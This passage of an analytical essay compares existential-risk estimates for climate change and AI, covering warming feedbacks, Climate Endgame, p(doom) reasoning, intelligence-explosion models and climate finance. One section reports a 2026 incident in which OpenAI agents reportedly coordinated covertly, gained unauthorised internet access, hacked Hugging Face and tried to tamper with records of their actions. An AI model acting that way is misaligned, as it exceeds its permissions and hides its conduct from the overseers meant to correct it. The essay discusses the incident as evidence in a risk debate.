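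The most alarming feedback in a published simulation involves the low clouds that shade large parts of the oceans. In 2019 Tapio Schneider and two colleagues found that these clouds could break up at around 1,200 ppm of CO2, nearly three times today's concentration, and that this would add about 8 °C of warming. Halstead writes that this could happen within years or decades. Total warming would then reach about 13 °C, the source of the worst cases above. Many scientists consider the simulation too simple, according to 80,000 Hours, though there is no consensus. Even if the simulation is right, the result would be an enormous catastrophe that some people would survive.

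### Warming as a risk factor

Nuclear war is the most obvious disaster that warming could make more likely. In *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction*, Luke Kemp, a Cambridge researcher and the lead author of *Climate Endgame*, cites estimates of more than five billion casualties from a full-scale nuclear war.

Halstead considers war between major powers the most important indirect danger, and thinks warming would most plausibly contribute by damaging harvests, which would set off civil conflicts that then draw in other states. There is some evidence for the last step, because countries in civil conflict are more likely to get into military disputes with others. The evidence that damaged harvests would set off civil conflicts is weaker. Researchers agree that climate has so far been a much smaller cause of civil conflict than poverty and weak government, but they disagree strongly about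 the future. They have also studied wars between states far less than civil conflicts. Halstead finds it difficult to see how warming could be an important driver of war between the United States and China or Russia, but finds a larger role in a conflict between India and Pakistan more plausible. 80,000 Hours tentatively mentions water scarcity in Kashmir as a possible trigger for such a conflict.

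Attempts to stop the warming could also cause war. Countries could spray reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet, and a neighbour might blame them for a drought. If something then interrupted the spraying, the warming it had masked would return abruptly. Kemp and colleagues raise the possibility of "warm wars", in which great powers fight over such schemes, climate damage or the right to emit. No one has observed such a conflict, so past civil wars are little help in estimating how likely one is.

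Mass displacement from warming is hard to measure. Kemp and colleagues mapped the places where the average annual temperature exceeds 29 °C. These now cover 0.8% of the Earth's land, mostly in the Sahara, and hold about 30 million people. Under a fairly high scenario for both emissions and population, around two billion people would live in such heat by 2070. Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, call that emissions scenario implausible. But the scenario produces about 2.8 °C of warming by 2070, which UNEP expects by 2100 on current policies, so emissions below that scenario may delay much of this heat without preventing it. Nobody knows how many of the two billion would leave or how their arrival elsewhere would affect politics.

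Kemp and colleagues laid their map of projected heat over an index of state fragility and found a striking overlap, which they think could become a belt of instability. They acknowledge that the index measures only current fragility, and some of these states may be much richer and better governed by 2070. The overlap also does not show that heat makes states fail, because many of the hottest countries are poor for other reasons and poverty weakens governments.

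Heat could ruin harvests in several countries in the same year. In a study that Kemp and colleagues cite in *Climate Endgame*, the yearly chance that the four largest maize exporters all lose more than 10% of their crop rises from 7% at 2 °C to 86% at 4 °C. *Climate Endgame* gives the four countries' share of world maize production as 87%, but that is their share of exports, a much smaller quantity. Halstead replies that these losses would come out of harvests much larger than today's. That is a good reason to doubt a worldwide famine, but a sudden price rise can cause unrest even when the world has enough food. The price spikes of 2007–08 and 2010–11 contributed to riots in many poor countries, though they did not lead to a general collapse.

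Warming could also worsen the aftermath of another catastrophe. Kemp and colleagues call this a latent risk, since harm that a stable world can manage may overwhelm one recovering from nuclear war. Halstead agrees that extreme warming would make rebuilding harder. 80,000 Hours adds that survivors might need fossil fuels that earlier generations had already burned.

Almost any serious social problem is a risk factor to some degree, so warming's ranking depends on how large a risk factor it is. Halstead thinks that someone worried about great-power war would do more good by working directly on relations between the powers. 80,000 Hours argues that an indirect cause deserves priority when it worsens many separate dangers, and doubts that climate change does so because there are few ways for humanity to go extinct. This argument seems weak, since 80,000 Hours says in the same profile that warming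 could contribute to war, bioterrorism and failures of international cooperation.

### How researchers reached their estimates

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the chance that climate change causes an existential catastrophe within a century at about 1 in 1,000. Émile Torres, a critic of longtermism (the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time), reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article "What 'longtermism' gets wrong about climate change" (2022) that Ord based the figure partly on unpublished research by Halstead. Later estimates are mostly lower, but they do not all measure the same thing.

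| Source | Outcome | Estimate | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | Existential catastrophe within 100 years | 1 in 1,000 | Judgement, partly based on Halstead's early research |
| 80,000 Hours | Extinction, directly | Under 1 in 1,000,000 | Guess after reviewing the physical limits |
| 80,000 Hours | Extinction, through other dangers | About 1 in 10,000 | Guess, scaled up from the direct figure |
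| Halstead | Extinction, directly, over all time | Hard to get above 1 in 100,000 | Several models |
| Halstead | Existential catastrophe, indirectly | Best guess 1 in 100,000, hard to get above 1 in 1,000 | Model of great-power war |

An earlier version of the 80,000 Hours profile put the direct risk at 1 in 10,000 and the indirect risk at 1 in 1,000. 80,000 Hours argues that the indirect risk should be at most a few orders of magnitude (factors of ten) larger than the direct risk. This limit has no obvious basis. A drought that could never kill everyone might still help to start a war that could, and the drought's death toll is a poor guide to the size of the war. The gap between the two estimates has since grown from a factor of 10 to a factor of 100, which suggests that the multiplier is not well grounded.

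Halstead tried to do better by modelling how much warming raises the risk of great-power war. Such a calculation multiplies at least three quantities: the chance of a great-power war, the share of that chance due to warming, and the chance that the war ends in an existential catastrophe. Invented values of 30%, 1% and 0.3% give 9 in a million, close to his best guess. If the last two values are each ten times higher, the result is 9 in 10,000, close to the level he finds it hard to exceed. Nobody has measured either of those two values. Halstead writes that many of the inputs have essentially no literature behind them and that a model can create false precision. He defends the exercise because people who reject his result can at least see which number they disagree with. That seems a reasonable justification for building the model, but not for placing much confidence in its output.

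Nineteen people reviewed Halstead's report, including Huber, who worked on the limits of heat stress; Andrew Watson, who studied the runaway greenhouse effect; the conflict researcher Cullen Hendrix; and the food economist Keith Wiebe. Two other reviewers, Matthew Burgess and Goodwin Gibbins, took opposing sides in the published exchange about *Climate Endgame*. The group is unusually qualified for a report outside a journal, but Halstead approached the reviewers himself, and he notes that they may not agree with everything he wrote. When he posted his summary on the effective altruism forum, critics complained that he had ignored most research on cascading climate disasters. He answered that *Climate Endgame* had appeared only two weeks earlier and that he had addressed the substance of the older claims.

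All three sources judge the risk to be low, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from three independent teams. Ord drew on Halstead, and 80,000 Hours thanks Halstead and three of his reviewers for comments on its profile.

### *Climate Endgame* and the replies to it

Kemp and colleagues give no probability of collapse. They argue that researchers have barely studied how likely it is, partly because climate policy focuses on the 1.5 and 2 °C targets and partly because scientists fear sounding alarmist. Of 2,143 papers on climate and health in one review, only 189 discussed more extreme effects or wider crises such as famine and conflict. The article defines a *global catastrophic risk* as the probability of losing a quarter of the world's population along with severe disruption of critical systems such as food. Under its definitions, climate change is a catastrophic *threat*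 if it is a plausible and significant contributor to that probability. Someone could accept that climate change is such a threat and still think the probability very small.

Kemp and colleagues also note that changes in climate contributed to the collapse or transformation of earlier societies and to all five major mass extinctions. Halstead answers that warm periods in the past 145 million years did not coincide with ecological disaster. Neither record closely matches the present, because past warm periods mostly developed far more slowly and ancient farming societies had no global food trade to fall back on. Kemp and colleagues point out, however, that a tightly connected world has its own weaknesses.

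Burgess and colleagues agreed that researchers should study catastrophic scenarios but denied that such scenarios are neglected. The high-emissions scenarios RCP8.5 and SSP5-8.5 account for about half of the scenario mentions in recent IPCC volumes on climate impacts. For a more plausible high case, with 2.1 to 3.5 °C of warming by 2100, they cited damage of about 2 to 15% of world GDP. Even in a pessimistic growth scenario, income per person more than doubles in most countries. They also warned that predictions of doom can do harm. Fears of overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s contributed to forced sterilisation and to China's one-child policy, and climate fears may be damaging young people's mental health.

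Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Burgess et al*, objected that counting mentions of a high-emissions scenario does not measure research on catastrophe. They are right, since a study of wheat yields under RCP8.5 is not a study of collapse. They also argued that disaster could follow from modest warming if societies are fragile or respond badly. To illustrate, they named five layers of risk: emissions, the Earth's response, impacts, social fragility and human responses. If each layer has a 99% chance of a non-catastrophic outcome and they are independent, then

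chance of catastrophe = 1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 5%

The arithmetic is correct, but the 5% result comes entirely from the assumed 99%. Assuming 99.9% gives 0.5%, and 99.99% gives 0.05%. The formula also treats a failure in any one layer as a catastrophe, yet high emissions do no harm unless the climate responds and people suffer the effects. If a catastrophe required all five layers to fail independently, the same 1% chances would give one in ten billion. The true figure must lie between 5% and that number, because the layers influence one another, and that range is far too wide to be useful. A similar calculation would give a 5% chance of catastrophe for almost any large social problem with several stages.

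### The actuaries' billions of deaths

Actuaries calculate risks for insurers and pension funds, and some of them think governments should treat the climate as regulators treat an insurance company. In *The risk of climate ruin*, Bettis, Dietz and Silver (2016) noted that insurers must hold capital against the chance of their own ruin, and proposed that discussions of emissions cuts start from an acceptable risk of the worst case. Bettis also co-wrote *Planetary Solvency* (Trust, Saye and colleagues, 2025), a broader version of the idea published by Britain's Institute and Faculty of Actuaries (IFoA) with the University of Exeter. A table in the report matched warming with deaths: more than two billion at 2 °C and more than four billion at 3 °C. The Guardian reported that 3 °C or more by 2050 could cause more than four billion deaths.

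According to climatetippingpoints.info's *Fact-Check* (2026), the table was a trial run of a method for analysing risk, and its figures were hypothetical numbers to be replaced after further study, not forecasts. David Spratt, an Australian writer who has long warned that warming threatens civilisation, tried to trace them. The table's caption credited earlier sections of the report, but Spratt (2026), in *4BD Launch Event*, found no such results there. Someone associated with the report told him that the numbers came from the definitions in *Climate Endgame*, and Kemp confirmed that he makes no such claim about deaths.

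That explanation fits the lower figure, two billion, which is a quarter of eight billion people. It doesn't explain the higher figure, four billion, because *Climate Endgame* defines no category at half the population. In any case, a threshold for calling an outcome catastrophic isn't evidence that 2 °C would cause it. The higher figure is also for 3 °C by 2050, far faster than current policies imply. In its web summary, IFoA makes the more defensible claim that mass mortality, displacement and conflict become more likely if nobody acts.

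### What economic models leave out

Much of the reassurance rests on two kinds of economic projection. Some models add up the damage from sources such as floods, lost crops and heat deaths, and Halstead reports that 4 °C of warming costs about 5% of world GDP in these models. Others infer the effect of temperature from past economic output, and some of these find a loss of around 25%. If income per person would otherwise triple by 2100, people would still be 2.85 times as rich as today after a 5% loss and 2.25 times as rich after a 25% loss.

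Models of the first kind leave out war, and they mostly assume a working economy that suffers some damage. Governments do not fall in these models, however severe the weather, so their failure to predict collapse is not evidence that collapse is unlikely. Halstead acknowledges that the models omit conflict, tipping points and possible effects on long-run growth, which is why he estimated the risk of war separately. Kemp and colleagues are right not to treat the economic projections as an upper limit on the danger.

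Leaving a danger out of an assessment makes the assessment incomplete, but it does not show that the danger is large. Showing a high risk would take other evidence, such as a record of warming having already caused wars between states, and existing research does not provide it. Incomes have risen in most of the world during the more than 1 °C of warming so far, although a much hotter world might behave differently.

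However, allowing for error in a tiny estimate can raise it much more than lower it. Suppose someone accepts Halstead's 1 in 100,000 but thinks there is a 5% chance that his method misses something important and that the true risk is 1 in 100. Her overall estimate is then at least 0.05 × 0.01, or 1 in 2,000, which is 50 times higher. Ord and two colleagues argued in 2010 that when a calculated risk is extremely small, the chance that the calculation is wrong may matter more than the result. The 5% and the 1 in 100 here are invented, and a sceptic could choose lower figures. But keeping the overall estimate near 1 in 100,000 would require great confidence about an under-researched subject. An estimate closer to Ord's 1 in 1,000 looks easier to defend, even for someone who thinks Halstead is right about every mechanism he examined.

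### Catastrophe short of extinction

Estimates of extinction risk from warming are low partly because survivors can rebuild, as Europe did after the Black Death killed at least a quarter of its population. But a million extra deaths a year from now until 2100 would total about 74 million, roughly the toll of the Second World War, without changing the chance of extinction.

80,000 Hours says it has thought less about catastrophes of this kind. It guesses that even in the worst 1% of scenarios, climate change is extremely unlikely to cause more than a billion premature deaths, with the deaths probably spread over something like a century. This guess still allows for hundreds of millions of deaths, which would be a global catastrophe despite falling short of the quarter of humanity in Kemp and colleagues' definition. The argument for the guess is also weaker than the argument against extinction,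 because knowing that some people could still grow food in a hotter world is enough to rule out extinction but gives little idea of how many would starve.

One such catastrophe, a shutdown of the Atlantic circulation, would not require extreme heat. It would make the lands around the North Atlantic colder and drier, and would probably weaken the monsoons that water crops in India and West Africa. Halstead reports that the modelled chance of a shutdown is 1 to 5% with 4 °C of warming, and thinks this is probably an underestimate. He thinks the consequences for people who depend on those rains could be dire. He ranks the shutdown among the most worrying known tipping points, but it adds almost nothing to his estimate of the chance of human extinction.

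## Comparing a probability for AI with a probability for climate

In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at about 1 in 10 from AI and 1 in 1,000 from climate change. People who rank AI risk first often cite these or similar figures. Critics reply that the AI figure is baseless, or that nobody can meaningfully compare the two.

### Measured and judged probabilities

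In 1662 the London merchant John Graunt found from parish death records that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before age six. Anyone with the same records could check his calculation. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* contrasts his figure with *p(doom)*, a person's stated probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster.

A *measured* probability, such as Graunt's figure, comes from counted cases or from a model tested against observations. A *judged* probability is a number that someone chooses to express their confidence after weighing evidence that does not produce a number by itself. Any p(doom) is judged. Nobody has yet built an AI system that outperforms people at everything, so there are no cases to count.

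Ord's 1 in 1,000 for climate change is also a judgement. Physics and observation support the steps from emissions to temperature and, less firmly, from temperature to failed harvests and deaths from heat. Nobody has measured the steps from there to permanent collapse. Physics does limit the possible damage, since there is too little fossil fuel to boil the oceans and too little ice to submerge the continents. Nobody knows of similar limits on what a very capable AI system could do. That makes the AI figure much less certain than the climate figure, but it is not a reason to think the AI figure is too high.

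Ord warned readers not to take his estimates as precise or completely objective. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes him as saying that their purpose was "to show the right order of magnitude".

The best-known recent p(doom) is from Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. After Coxon resigned in September 2026, Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). MyJoyOnline reported that he called the risk from existing models low and was worried about future systems that can improve themselves. Hinton told the BBC that the estimate was "not unreasonable", according to the science writer Philip Ball in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026). Windows Central reported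 that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given a figure of 25%, but for a vaguer disastrous outcome.

Hubinger's estimate covers extinction within ten years, while Ord's covers a century and includes futures in which people survive but permanently lose control. If Hubinger's 10% applied to every decade, the chance over a century would be about 65%, though he may well expect the danger to be concentrated in the next few years. Spread evenly, Ord's figure for climate change comes to about 1 in 10,000 per decade, and the true figure for the next decade is probably lower because the worst warming comes later. Over ten years, Hubinger's AI estimate is therefore at least a thousand times Ord's climate estimate.

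In *Existential Change*, Beard and Kemp argue that "existential risk" is too vague when defined as the loss of humanity's "potential", and that researchers then substitute easier questions, such as whether warming will make the Earth uninhabitable. This is a fair criticism of some climate estimates, and it applies at least as much to AI, where one person's p(doom) may include a permanent dictatorship and another's may not.

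### The hundredfold break-even

Someone who accepts Ord's climate figure must believe that his AI figure is a hundred times too high before the two risks draw level (0.1 ÷ 0.001 = 100). The errors could also be shared between the two figures. If the AI risk is really 1 in 100 and the climate risk is also 1 in 100, each of Ord's estimates is wrong by a factor of ten, and there is no gap at all. The break-even therefore depends on the climate estimate as well:

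| Chance of existential catastrophe from climate change | Source | How many times too high a 1 in 10 figure for AI must be to draw level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | A pessimist, for illustration | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | Ord | 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 80,000 Hours, indirect risk | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | Halstead, indirect risk | 10,000 |

In his lecture *The Precipice revisited*, Ord (2024) said that climate risk was decreasing because of progress on emissions and a better understanding of climate sensitivity. According to Broad and Metz (2026), in *AI could possibly end humanity but how are humans supposed to process*, he has found no clear direction in the overall risk from AI. On his view, the ratio of AI risk to climate risk has therefore probably grown.

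Judged probabilities of unprecedented events can easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred. Suppose Maria, a sceptic, thinks there is a 1% chance that Ord is right about AI, and otherwise puts the risk at zero. Her overall probability is 0.01 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000, which equals his figure for climate. To put AI below climate on this measure, she must be more than 99% sure that he is wrong. She should also allow for error in the climate figure, but if she gives a 5% weight to a climate risk of 1 in 100, the weight on Ord's AI figure that makes the two risks equal rises only from 1% to about 1.5%.

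This calculation can be abused. If a cult leader announced a 50% chance that the world would end next year, a listener who gave him a 1% weight would have to believe in a 0.5% chance. The listener should give him far less than 1%, because nothing suggests that his estimate is reliable. For AI, the question is whether the people who state high probabilities have enough evidence to justify even a 1% weight.

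The philosopher David Thorstad doubts the estimates for both AI and climate. In his blog series "Exaggerating the Risks", he argues that existential risk is substantially lower than many leading effective altruists believe. He examines Ord's and Halstead's work on climate, and then a report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith on AI systems that seek power. Carlsmith argued that power is useful for almost any goal, so a capable system with the wrong goals would tend to seek it. Thorstad replied that seeking some power falls far short of taking it from all of humanity, and that Carlsmith had said little to support that last step, which is a serious gap in his argument. But even if Thorstad is right about both risks, AI still ranks above climate unless its figure shrinks a hundred times more than the climate figure.

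### Whether the chance of an AI catastrophe is minuscule

Hattiangadi and colleagues, a group of philosophers and computer scientists, argue that a high p(doom) depends on the expectation that companies will soon build AGI. They say that nobody can give a precise roadmap to AGI and that there is no evidence AI systems will find one on their own. They conclude that any rational estimate of p(doom) should be "minuscule".

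Their premises are mostly reasonable, but the conclusion does not follow from them. When no one knows how to do something, the probability that it will be done can still be high or low. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms, and nuclear reactors existed within ten years. Alchemists also did not know how to make gold, and they failed for centuries. Not knowing how justifies a wide range of estimates, but choosing the bottom of that range requires further evidence, such as signs that progress has stalled.

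They also ask why, if people cannot build machines more intelligent than people, the machines they do build should be able to. But the engineers who built the first chess computer to defeat a world champion could not have beaten him themselves. Automated researchers might also succeed by being faster and far more numerous than human researchers, without being more intelligent.

Hattiangadi and colleagues call climate change an existential risk, yet nobody can specify the steps from 2.8 °C of warming to human extinction or permanent collapse. If the lack of such a roadmap makes the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI minuscule, it does the same for climate change. A better reason to treat the two differently is that warming is already under way and scientists have tested their predictions of it, whereas AGI may never arrive. This is good reason to be confident that climate change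 will do great harm, but it adds little to the case that the harm will be existential.

Their other main claim is that the race to build AGI makes the climate risk worse. Even if AI's electricity demand raised the existential risk from warming by a tenth, which is a generous assumption, that would add only 1 in 10,000 on Ord's figures, a thousandth of his estimate for AI. The claim therefore matters mainly to people who already think the existential risk from AI is tiny, or who care most about climate damage short of collapse.

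### What the expert case establishes

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) is the main target of Hattiangadi and colleagues. Its 22 authors include Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves, and senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper considers whether AI systems that do AI research could set off an *intelligence explosion*, a feedback loop that compresses years of progress into months or less. Hattiangadi and colleagues overstate its forecast when they write that it predicts full automation of AI research by 2028. Chan and colleagues wrote that "some tentative extrapolations" suggest AI will be able to do research projects lasting months by mid-2028, and that full automation within the next few years "should be taken seriously".

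They rely partly on companies' reports about themselves. Anthropic says that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. Chan and colleagues also estimate that one leading company's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, if AI systems reached expert level at today's running costs.

Whether that workforce would cause an explosion depends on how fast good ideas run out. Chan and colleagues use a standard model from the economics of innovation. Once AI does all the research, and if computing power and data are not bottlenecks,

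growth rate of software quality = *c* × *A*^(*λ* − *β*)

*A* is the quality of the software, *c* is a constant, *λ* measures how much extra researchers speed up progress, and *β* measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Progress speeds up if *λ* is larger than *β* and slows down if it is smaller. The average results of an earlier study of three areas of AI research are *λ* = 1.40 and *β* = 1.01, so each doubling of quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. With an initial doubling time of 4.5 months, progress would be ten times faster after about a year and a half, and a year's worth of today's progress would take five weeks. If *λ* were 0.81 instead, each doubling would take 15% longer than the last, and there would be no explosion.

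The data do not rule out the slower case. Progress accelerates only if the ratio *λ*/*β* exceeds 1, and its 90% ranges for the three areas are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Chan and colleagues also note that computing power grew rapidly over the period that produced these estimates, so some of the apparent progress in software may have come from better hardware. On the limited evidence available, an explosion driven by software alone is impossible if research experiments need proportionally more computing power as models grow, and nobody yet knows whether they do. Hattiangadi and colleagues are therefore right that bottlenecks could stop the process, but Chan's group had already discussed most of those they name. Hattiangadi's group makes a more original objection that AI may need a conceptual breakthrough nobody has had, which the model cannot test for.

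Chan and colleagues give no probability of extinction, which they mention only as the extreme end of what might follow if people lost control of AI. Getting from their work to a p(doom) takes at least two more steps. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance of an intelligence explosion this century, a 10% chance that people then lose control, and a 10% chance that losing control ends in an existential catastrophe. Multiplying these gives 1 in 1,000, the same as Ord's figure for climate. Raising each chance to 30% gives 2.7%, which is 27 times as high. These chances are invented, and multiplying them ignores other routes to disaster, such as a terrorist who uses AI to design a pathogen. Still, a person can doubt every step quite strongly and end up near the climate figure, and calling the risk minuscule requires much stronger doubts.

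### How much the 2026 incidents count

The two sides draw opposite conclusions from the most striking recent evidence, the July incident at Hugging Face. About 1,200 OpenAI agents, AI systems that act on their own over many steps, were supposed to work separately on cybersecurity tests. According to Chan and colleagues, they coordinated through a makeshift message board, got internet access without permission, hacked Hugging Face and tried to tamper with records of their actions. Chan's group presents this as an example of AI systems escaping containment.

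Hattiangadi and colleagues call the models' behaviour "reward hacking", which means performing a task in a way the designers did not intend. Even robot vacuum cleaners do this. OpenAI had trained the models to be persistent, removed many safeguards and left them running for weeks with too little supervision. Hattiangadi and colleagues hold the company fully responsible and consider talk of machines "going rogue" misleading, because the models lack human intentions.

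They may be right about intentions, but a system can be dangerous without having any. OpenAI's responsibility is also less reassuring than it sounds, because the fear is that developers will run powerful systems carelessly. But the incident involved test systems with reduced safeguards, and OpenAI could still switch them off. The incident is fair evidence that companies temporarily lose control of their systems, but very weak evidence that such systems could kill everyone.

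The strength of evidence for a theory depends on how much more likely the evidence would be if the theory were true than if it were false. Suppose the incident was twice as likely if the world is heading for an AI catastrophe as if it is not. Someone who began at 10% should then move to about 18%, and someone who began at 0.1% should move to about 0.2%. Moving the sceptic from 0.1% to 10% would take evidence about 111 times more likely if a catastrophe is coming. Nothing that happened in 2026 comes close to that, because critics who expected reward hacking could have predicted much of it. Both camps can therefore update sensibly on the same news and still disagree almost as much as before.

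Starting probabilities matter a great deal, and some critics distrust the origins of the high ones. Zack Korman, who founded an AI security company, told Broad and Metz that he was at Oxford when this subculture developed there, and that too many thinkers now interpret every event through a story they have told for more than a decade. Branton DeMoss, an AI researcher at Oxford, told them he disagrees with the framing of the debate, which he said is older than the recent boom in neural networks. Ball objects to the framing more than to the numbers. He thinks the industry has been allowed to set the terms of the debate, and that the public wrongly assumes the people who make AI must know best. People who build AI systems do learn what the systems can do, but they learn much less about what would follow for civilisation. These are reasons to give insiders' figures less weight, but they don't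 show what the right figure is.

### Past alarms and Exxon's memos

Past warnings might show how much to trust warnings about AI, if people could agree on which ones are similar. *p(Doom) Is Stupid* (2026), by two Breakthrough Journal writers who have long criticized environmental predictions of doom, draws on what they learned from disputes over climate change and nuclear power. They claim no expertise in AI. They advise examining the actual pathways to catastrophe and the assumptions behind precise-looking numbers, and they expect new risks to be much like old ones, with practical remedies readily available.

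They apply this to a 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, of how AI could cause extinction. RAND ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there are too few usable warheads to kill everyone, though enough to kill hundreds of millions or perhaps billions. It found it plausible that AI could cause extinction by secretly making huge quantities of extremely potent greenhouse gases. They ask why an AI able to commandeer that much industry in secret could not simply make more warheads.

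The question suggests that RAND's team dismissed the nuclear route too quickly, not that the greenhouse route is impossible. More broadly, the essay argues that focusing on extinction distracts from catastrophes that kill hundreds of millions. This matters for the ranking because climate change is much more likely to cause a global catastrophe than an existential one. But counting all global catastrophes cannot lower the probability for AI, since any extinction caused by AI is also a catastrophe. It raises both probabilities and probably narrows the ratio between them.

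*Climate Is Looming Over the AI Existential Risk Conversation* (2026), Robinson Meyer's essay for the climate news site Heatmap, opens with an environmental warning that proved correct. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, Exxon's scientists told its executives that burning fossil fuels could have "potentially catastrophic" effects on the climate. A senior scientist warned that there might be only five to ten years before hard choices about energy became critical. Exxon funded serious research, but in the late 1980s its leaders began a campaign to persuade the public that the science was unsettled. Meyer sees a parallel with a fast-growing AI company whose own researchers say its products could be catastrophic.

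Exxon's scientists had good grounds for their warnings. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, by Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, examined 16 temperature projections in 12 documents, including seven internal memos from 1977 to 1985, and found the projections skilful and accurate, according to Harvard Magazine's *Documenting Climate Change Deception* (2023).

The parallel supports taking insiders seriously when their warnings run against their employer's interests, but it gives weaker support for their numbers. Exxon's scientists used established physics to predict a measurable quantity, which others had checked within a few decades. Hubinger's 10% does not come from a comparable model. Even if AI never harmed anyone, he would not be proven wrong, because he thinks survival is the most likely outcome.

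Another difference is that Exxon's executives knew more than they told the public, whereas AI executives warn of extinction in public, and critics such as Ball suspect them of profiting from these warnings. But Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers tone down their language in the press and express more fear in private, as Axios reported. If that is true, the public statements understate what insiders believe, though insiders can sincerely believe things that are wrong.

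### Years or decades to act

Warming builds up over decades, and late action still helps. At roughly 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, five years of emissions add about 0.1 °C to peak warming. That loss is lasting, but every tonne people avoid emitting afterward still reduces the damage. Cutting emissions remains worthwhile even though the Exxon scientist's window of five to ten years closed long ago.

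A fast intelligence explosion might leave no such second chance. Chan and colleagues warn that it may be too late to act once one begins. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Ord worries that self-improving AI could advance faster than safety research, deliberation inside the companies and society's ability to respond. Safety work done after that point might be useless.

It is uncertain how soon this could happen. The extrapolation to mid-2028 relies on tests of the longest task that AI systems can complete, measured by how long it takes a human expert. That length doubled about every seven months at first and has doubled about every three months since 2024. If AI systems could reliably do one day's work in September 2026, they would need nearly six doublings to reach three months of work, or about 60 working days. They would get there in early 2028 at the recent pace and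 in early 2030 at the older pace. An AI system that can complete a long test task may also still be unable to run a research laboratory. Oren Etzioni, the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, told Broad and Metz that "we are very far away" from the dangers people fear, and that he worries much more about an escaped virus.

The timing argument is strong only in proportion to the chance that the fast forecasts hold. Imagine a donor who will fund both causes, one now and the other in five years. Assume that delay costs climate work 10% of its value, and that it costs AI work everything if AI moves fast and nothing if it moves slowly. Funding AI first is then better whenever

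*p* × (value of AI work) > 0.1 × (value of climate work)

where *p* is the chance that AI moves fast. If *p* is 20%, AI should go first as long as its work is worth more than half as much as the climate work. If *p* is 1%, AI work must be worth more than ten times as much. A short deadline can also weaken the case for spending, because a grant that takes three years to produce results is useless if the danger arrives in two.

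## Climate spending, AI safety spending and neglectedness

Besides comparing probabilities, people who rank AI risk first usually argue that climate change receives thousands of times as much money as AI safety, so an extra dollar should do more good on AI. The gap is that large if one counts every kind of money, but far smaller if one counts only donations. It narrowed in 2026, when donors probably gave AI safety two or three times as much as the year before.

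### The value of the next dollar

Funders tend to pick the most promising projects first, so each extra dollar usually does less good than the one before. A common way to model this is to assume *logarithmic returns*, meaning that every doubling of spending removes the same share of the problem. Suppose a problem causes harm *H*, each doubling removes a share *s* of it, and the world already spends *x*. Raising spending to *x* from some lower level *x*₀ then prevents

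harm prevented = *H* × *s* × log₂(*x* / *x*₀)

The next dollar is worth the slope of that curve:

value of the next dollar ≈ 1.44 × *H* × *s* / *x*

Here *H* is scale, *s* is solvability and 1/*x* is neglectedness. The 1.44 is the same for every problem, so it drops out of any comparison. If two problems are equally large and solvable, but one gets 100 times as much money, the next dollar does 100 times as much good when spent on the less-funded problem. Doubling a problem's funding halves the value of the next dollar.

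Nobody has shown that spending on either climate or AI safety follows this curve. Some work achieves little until spending reaches a threshold. For example, a campaign for a law may achieve almost nothing if it falls one vote short, so the money that wins the last vote produces nearly all of the benefit. A problem with very little funding may therefore be one where nobody has yet spent enough to get a result.

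Returns can also increase. *Global Landscape of Climate Finance 2026*, the latest count by the research organisation Climate Policy Initiative (Abraham, de Aragão Fernandes and colleagues, 2026), reports that the cost of electricity from new solar plants fell by about 90% between 2010 and 2024. It attributes the competitiveness of renewable energy to early policy support and investment, so a dollar spent on solar panels today buys far more clean power than it did when the world spent much less. In one sense this supports the formula, because the early money did extra good by making later money more productive. But it also means that heavy spending on a technology is not always a sign that the next dollar will do little.

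AI safety work may be limited by a shortage of experienced people. In late 2025 MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. It concluded that organisations turn away promising candidates because they have too few senior researchers to supervise them. MATS has an interest in this diagnosis because it provides training, but the shortage is plausible in a young field, and funding can't quickly produce researchers with ten years of experience. For a few years the formula may therefore overstate what an extra dollar for hiring would achieve, and understate the value of a dollar that helps to produce more supervisors.

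Most comparisons use a single year's spending for *x*. Total spending to date might be the better measure for research, because its results accumulate, and it would make a fast-growing field such as AI safety look more neglected.

### Where two trillion dollars of climate finance goes

Abraham and colleagues count all public and private money invested in cutting emissions or adapting to warming. The total was $2.008 trillion in 2024, twice the 2019 figure and the first above $2 trillion. Growth has slowed every year since 2021, from 30% that year to 6% in 2024. Their preliminary figure for 2025 is $2.06 trillion, up about 2.5%. Part of the latest slowdown comes from a drop in Chinese investment in large solar and wind farms. Some of it may also reflect falling prices, since the same solar farm now costs less.

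Private investors supplied about $1.26 trillion of the 2024 total. Banks and other commercial lenders put in $572 billion, households $333 billion and companies $327 billion. Governments, public development banks and state-owned companies supplied the remaining $750 billion, approximately. Energy received $954 billion, transport $497 billion, and buildings and infrastructure $364 billion. Industry, farming, forests, water and everything else received less than a tenth of the total. Adaptation received $64 billion, about 3% of the total, and another $36 billion went to both adaptation and mitigation.

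Much of the money counted as climate spending is ordinary investment or shopping. Household spending included $111 billion on battery-electric cars and $87 billion on small solar systems. The count generally includes the whole cost of an investment, not just the extra cost of choosing a clean version, so a family that would have bought a petrol car anyway adds the full price of its electric one. Only grants ($134 billion) and low-interest public loans ($51 billion) clearly involve someone giving up a normal return, and together they make up about 9% of the total.

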